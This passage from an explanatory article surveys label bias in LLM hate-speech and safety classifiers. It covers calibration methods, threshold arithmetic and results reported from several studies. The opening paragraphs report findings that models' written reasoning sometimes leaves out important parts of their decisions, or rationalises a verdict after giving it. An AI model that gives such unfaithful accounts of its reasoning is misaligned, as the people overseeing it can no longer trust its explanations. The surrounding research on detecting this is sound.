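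More recent models have similar problems. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers changed prompts to test explanations from ordinary use, and found cases where a model's written reasoning left out important parts of its decision. The results were more encouraging in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), where larger models succeeded more often when asked to edit a text so that their own verdict would change. However, one style of prompt made the edits look more like what a person would choose but less faithful.

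Wang and Song also compared the reasons their models gave. In 30 templates, Hy4 missed the statement about women but caught the same statement about at least one other group. In 22 of these, it explained the miss by describing the statement as personal or not aimed at a group, but cited protected status in its explanation for another group. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hostility towards a group.

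Wang and Song treat these reasons as the model's stated standards, not as a record of how it reached its verdict. This is sensible, because the different verdicts could have caused the different reasons. The prompt asked for the label before the reason, so after answering "not hateful" the model may have produced a reason to fit that label, and "it's only personal" is an obvious one.

The wording of the prompt also affects the explanations a model gives. The researchers who studied topic associations found GPT's explanations of its false positives vague and repetitive, but their prompt asked the model to explain why the comment was toxic, which gave it little opportunity to say that the comment was harmless.

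A model's stated reason can still suggest what to test next. If Hy4 misses "I really can't stand women like you" because the sentence sounds personal, removing "like you" should make Hy4 more likely to catch it. Hy4 also explained some of its new errors by writing that immigrants "are not listed among the protected groups". These errors appeared only after Wang and Song added the definition, which supports this explanation. Adding immigration status to the list and rerunning the same sentences would test it directly.

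## What calibration and other corrections can repair

A model that labels nearly every tweet hateful may still give the hateful tweets a higher probability of being hateful than the harmless ones. Calibration is meant to use this difference to separate them. It estimates the model's bias toward each label regardless of the text, then corrects the probabilities for it. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) compares this to zeroing a weighing scale. Researchers also use "calibration" to mean making a model's confidence match its accuracy, which is a different goal.

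### Three ways to estimate the preference

Contextual calibration, a method from Zhao and colleagues, gives the model an input without content, such as "N/A". In one example, the prompt contained a negative film review and a positive one, followed by "N/A" where the next review would go. GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. Contextual calibration divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A", so the review is now labelled positive only if the original probability of "positive" is above 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities for "N/A", an empty string and a mask symbol. This estimate of the model's bias applies only to one prompt, because changing the examples or their order would change it.

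Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues, replaces "N/A" with random words from the dataset, the same strings that they use to measure domain-label bias. The corrected answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in L} \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(y \mid C)}$$

where P̄(y | C) is the label prior, averaged over 20 strings.

GPT-J's prior on TweetEval-hate was 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral". If it gives a tweet 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", the uncorrected answer is "hate". The correction divides each probability by its prior, so "hate" scores 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, "neutral" scores 0.10 / 0.05, or 2, and the answer becomes "neutral". A tweet with 0.98 and 0.02 would score about 1.03 and 0.40 and stay "hate". After correction, the model labels a tweet "hate" only if it gives that label a higher probability for the tweet than for random words from the same dataset.

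Random English words wouldn't have helped here. GPT-J had no preference when given them, so dividing by that prior changes nothing.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses a batch of real, unlabelled texts instead of artificial inputs. It averages the model's log-probability for each label across the batch, then subtracts that average from each text's log-probability for that label. This requires no extra queries, and about ten texts were enough for good results in the paper's tests.

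One objection to artificial inputs is that they can carry meaning. In one task, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model favours "yes". Here, contextual calibration lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81% to 57%, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 66%, while batch calibration raised it to 82%. Over 13 tasks, the same model averaged 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual, 65.0% with domain-context and 74.4% with batch calibration. None of the tasks was about hate speech, and all but one involved more than one sentence, where artificial inputs seem to do worst. A hate speech classifier usually reads a single post, so these averages probably make domain-context calibration look worse than it would be for moderation.

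Domain-context calibration needs 20 extra queries for each prompt, which is trivial if the prompt never changes. But some developers pick new labelled examples for every text. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the prior then changes each time, and that estimating it separately for every text takes a great deal of computation. For 10,000 tweets, domain-context calibration would need 200,000 extra queries.

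### Results on GPT-J and GPT-3

Fei and colleagues tested the first two methods on models that are now outdated. The table shows average macro-F1 on three tweet datasets (hate, irony and offensive language), with eight labelled examples in the prompt. Text-davinci-002 is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context |
|---|---|---|---|
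| GPT-J | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3, with a task instruction | 47.7 | 54.6 | 68.6 |
| Text-davinci-002 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 71.9 |
| Text-davinci-002, with a task instruction | 64.1 | 56.7 | 68.1 |

Domain-context calibration helped in every row of the results table. Contextual calibration did little to help GPT-J and hurt text-davinci-002. When the prompt had no examples, contextual calibration cut GPT-J's score from 56.0 to 30.9.

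On TweetEval-hate alone, GPT-J's macro-F1 rose from 32.8 uncorrected to 36.4 with contextual calibration and 61.2 with domain-context calibration. GPT-3's rose from 36.8 to 49.5 and 59.0. Domain-context calibration was a large improvement on labelling nearly everything hateful, but it didn't make either model a good classifier. If GPT-J's remaining errors fell equally on both classes, a macro-F1 of 61.2 would mean it got almost four in ten tweets wrong. Crowd workers scored 72 on nearly the same tweets.

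To see why their method worked better, Fei and colleagues changed one feature at a time. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped, partly because "N/A" pushed GPT-J towards "positive" on reviews. Strings as long as a typical text helped more, and taking the words from the dataset gave another large gain. On TweetEval-hate, GPT-J's bias towards "hate" shrank gradually as the strings included more of the dataset's words, but adding more random English words didn't remove it.

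### Instruction-tuned models

Reif and Schwartz found that domain-context calibration often didn't carry over to instruction-tuned models, although the gains for text-davinci-002 had suggested it would. On their 279 tasks, it helped most when the prompt had few or no examples. For instruction-tuned models given eight or more examples, it mostly failed to improve performance or reduce bias. Contextual calibration made these models considerably more biased.

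Reif and Schwartz suspect that the artificial inputs are to blame. Instruction tuning uses carefully written texts, so a string of random words is unlike anything the model saw during that training, and its response may say little about how it treats real texts. They therefore developed leave-one-out calibration, which uses the labelled examples already in the prompt:

1. Take one example out of the prompt and ask the model to classify its text, with the others still in place. Otherwise the model could copy the answer.
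2. Repeat this for every example.
3. Average the probabilities within each true class, and then average the classes.
4. Divide by the result, as in the other methods.

Suppose the prompt has four hateful and four neutral examples. If the model gives "hate" an average probability of 0.9 on the hateful ones and 0.7 on the neutral ones, the estimated prior is 0.8, and a new text needs a probability above 0.8 to count as hateful.

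With eight or 16 examples, this method clearly beat the two older ones on performance and on both of Reif and Schwartz's bias measures. With four examples, it was often about as good as the better of the two. Even after this correction, accuracy differed considerably between classes.

They also compared calibration with fine-tuning, training a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) on 16 labelled examples for each task. Fine-tuning improved performance in every setting, by far more than contextual or domain-context calibration did. It also made accuracy more even across classes, although the average label probabilities became more lopsided. Leave-one-out calibration came close to fine-tuning in performance, left less bias on both measures, and took much less computation.

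Like their bias measurements, these averages are better evidence about label bias in general than about hate speech.

### Calibration only moves a threshold

With two labels, the corrected rule chooses "hate" when

$$\frac{P(\text{hate} \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(\text{hate} \mid C)} > \frac{P(\text{neutral} \mid x, C)}{\bar{P}(\text{neutral} \mid C)}$$

Rearranging this and taking logarithms gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{hate} \mid x, C)}{P(\text{neutral} \mid x, C)} > \log \frac{\bar{P}(\text{hate} \mid C)}{\bar{P}(\text{neutral} \mid C)}$$

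The left side is the text's log-odds. The right side doesn't contain x, so it is a threshold that is the same for every text. An uncorrected model uses a threshold of zero. GPT-J's prior of 0.95 moves the threshold to about 2.9.

Guo and Yuan write all the common methods in this form. Contextual calibration sets the threshold at the log-odds for the input "N/A". Domain-context calibration uses the log-odds for random words from the dataset, and batch calibration uses the average log-odds of the batch. Leave-one-out calibration fits too, because it also divides by a fixed prior.

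A threshold decides where to cut a ranked list of texts. It can't change their order. Here are five invented texts, ranked by log-odds, with the answers that three thresholds would give:

| Text | Log-odds | Threshold 0 | Threshold 1.6 | Threshold 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 3.0 | hate | hate | hate |
| Hard non-hateful | 2.6 | hate | hate | neutral |
| Hateful | 2.2 | hate | hate | neutral |
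| Plain non-hateful | 1.0 | hate | neutral | neutral |
| Plain non-hateful | 0.6 | hate | neutral | neutral |
| Correct answers | | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Without correction, the model classifies all five texts as hateful. A threshold of 1.6 corrects both plain texts and raises macro-F1 from 0.29 to 0.80. Batch calibration would do equally well, because it would set the threshold at the average of the five scores, 1.88. The hard text is still misclassified in both cases. No threshold classifies all five texts correctly, because the hard text needs a threshold of at least 2.6, and the model then misses the hateful text that scores 2.2.

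Sometimes a model ranks the texts correctly and only the cut-off is wrong. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which GPT-3, with one film review prompt, produced many false positives at the usual cut-off of 50%. Moving the cut-off to 68% would have given an accuracy of 94%.

Some hard examples can be repaired too. If the hard text in the table had scored 1.4, a threshold of 1.6 would have fixed it along with the plain ones. This probably happened on TweetEval-hate, where nearly three quarters of the non-hateful test tweets contain a phrase that usually signalled hate in the training data. If the calibrated GPT-J had labelled all of those tweets hateful, its macro-F1 couldn't have exceeded about 55, even with every other tweet right. Its macro-F1 averaged 61.2, so it must have labelled some of those tweets correctly.

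In the toy model of charged words, by contrast, calibration doesn't help when the corpus is half hateful and half hard. Every text in that corpus contains two charged words and has log-odds of 4. The prior from random strings is 0.90, which puts the threshold at about 2.2, so the calibrated model still labels everything hateful. A higher threshold wouldn't help, because both kinds of text have the same score. So even if hard examples cause part of a dataset's domain-label bias, removing the bias won't necessarily repair the model's errors on them.

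### *Label Collapse*: the same corrections on newer models

Guo and Yuan tested these corrections on five models in *Label Collapse* (October 2026). They used 20 pairs of label names on film reviews and on XSTest, which contains both safe prompts that look unsafe and prompts that are unsafe. For example, a question about how to kill a computer process is safe despite the verb. Safe prompts like this closely resemble hard non-hateful examples.

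Two of the models, Qwen3.5 and a diffusion model called iLLaDA, output "unsafe" almost every time. iLLaDA never output "safe" in the 51 settings with four or more labelled examples.

Guo and Yuan trace the failures largely to the label names rather than to the alarming words in the prompts. When the labels were "clean" and "toxic", both models split their answers fairly evenly. Guo and Yuan also measured which label each model preferred when the prompt held nothing but the slot for the answer. The texts' vocabulary can't explain that preference, because these prompts contained no text to classify. Across all the label pairs, the preference matched the direction of the later failure in 28 of the 37 cases where they could compare the two.

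The label names aren't the full explanation, though. Without labelled examples, iLLaDA leaned slightly towards "safe", and the examples turned it towards "unsafe".

With eight labelled examples, 45 combinations of model and label pair collapsed, meaning the model gave at least 80% of the texts the same label. Domain-context and contextual calibration each repaired only 16, while batch calibration brought all 45 back to a roughly even split and restored accuracy in 36.

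The difference between 45 and 36 fits the threshold argument. In the 36 cases, the model had ranked the texts reasonably well, but nearly all their scores fell on the same side of zero. In the other nine, the ranking was uninformative, so splitting the texts evenly was no better than guessing.

The artificial inputs often failed because the model's preference for one label was weaker on them than on real texts. Suppose real texts have average log-odds of 6 in favour of "unsafe", and "N/A" has log-odds of 3. Contextual calibration moves the threshold to 3, which most of the texts still exceed. It repaired none of the 18 cases, among the most extreme failures, in which the preference on empty inputs was less than 55% as strong as the average preference on real texts.

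On XSTest, contextual calibration left iLLaDA's answers at "unsafe". It raised Qwen3.5's share of "safe" answers to between 45% and 47%, but only when the prompt had many labelled examples. We can't tell from a balanced share whether the model now separates safe prompts from unsafe ones. Nor can we tell from the count of 36, because many of the 45 cases involved film reviews.

The gap was even wider in a further experiment with four labels per text, where batch calibration repaired 92% of the collapsed cases and contextual calibration repaired about 5%.

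### When hateful texts are rare

Batch calibration uses the average log-odds of the batch as its threshold, so the threshold depends on how many of the texts are hateful. Guo and Yuan's test sets suited this method because they contained equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts.

Suppose hateful texts average 3.0 and harmless ones 1.0. In a balanced batch, the threshold is halfway between them, at 2.0. In the Twitter audit, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, the threshold drops to about 1.006. If the harmless tweets' scores are spread evenly around 1.0, almost half of them exceed the threshold. Out of 10,000 tweets, the classifier would wrongly flag nearly 5,000 to catch at most 29 hateful ones. In a queue of reported posts that were mostly hateful, it would make the opposite mistake and clear many of the hateful posts.

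Zhou and colleagues offer a version that could reduce this problem, in which they multiply the correction by a strength chosen using labelled texts. It gained only one percentage point on average, but 8.9 points on CB and 5.7 on MRPC, two datasets with uneven classes. Guo and Yuan regard batch calibration as a way to locate a bias, not as a fix for a deployed system, because it needs access to the test batch.

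Domain-context calibration may share the weakness. If a model added up a fixed score for each word, random strings would have about the same average log-odds as the real texts, and the two methods would choose similar thresholds. But the two methods performed very differently in Guo and Yuan's tests, so real models evidently don't behave quite like this.

Leave-one-out calibration gives each class equal weight, so a rare class doesn't distort it, but it needs labelled examples of both classes. A platform with a few hundred labelled posts can use a simpler method, which is to try different thresholds on them and keep the one that catches the most hate at a false positive rate it can accept.

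### Corrections that can change the order

A correction can rank a hard example below the hateful texts only if it uses more than the two label probabilities or changes how the model computes them.

Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, make a similar criticism of the threshold methods. They illustrate it with a model that is only 30% accurate because it has the two classes mostly the wrong way round. Moving the threshold gets it to 50% at best. Their alternative multiplies the log-odds m by a slope w and adds a shift b, learning both from the labelled examples in the prompt:

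$$\text{corrected log-odds} = w\,m + b$$

A negative slope reverses the order of the scores, which raises the accuracy in their illustration to 80%. It wouldn't help with the five texts in the table, because the hard one scores between the two hateful ones and would still be between them after a reversal.

A more flexible method uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it calculates next-word probabilities. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) averages the hidden states of labelled texts for each class and gives a new text the label of the nearer average. Two texts with the same log-odds can have different hidden states, so this method can separate texts that no threshold could. With 16 labelled texts per class, it beat contextual, domain-context and batch calibration on average over ten datasets, for all six models tested. But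 if none of the harmless labelled texts contained charged words, the two averages might differ mainly in how many such words the texts contain, and the method would again misclassify hard examples. It also requires access to the model's hidden states.

Training on hard examples is the most direct approach. Goldzycher and colleagues got better results on both neutral mentions of groups and direct threats with a mixture of hard examples than with newspaper sentences alone. Shifting a threshold cannot improve both at once. Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned on ordinary examples, so their results show little about fine-tuning on hard ones.

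A prompt can also change the order. The prompt that taught GPT-4 to distinguish use from mention removed most of its false positives on counter-speech, while causing it to miss little additional hate speech. Including definitions of hate speech in prompts has had much less consistent effects. Information about the writer could in principle resolve some cases that are unclear from the text alone, such as reclaimed slurs, but attempts to supply it have had mixed results so far.

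Prompts and calibration can also work together. Adding task instructions barely changed GPT-3's uncorrected score on the three tweet datasets, but with domain-context calibration, the instructions raised the score from 61.8 to 68.6. They had probably improved the ranking even without calibration, with the model's bias towards one label hiding the improvement. But the same instructions lowered text-davinci-002's calibrated score from 71.9 to 68.1.

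Developers who can see the label probabilities can check which kind of problem they have by pairing each hateful text with each hard non-hateful one and counting how often the hateful text has the higher log-odds. For the five texts above, it does in one of the two pairs, which is no better than chance. When the hateful texts are paired with the plain ones instead, they have the higher log-odds in all four pairs. Calibration doesn't change these counts. If a new prompt or more training raises the count for the hard texts, the model has become better at telling them from hate.
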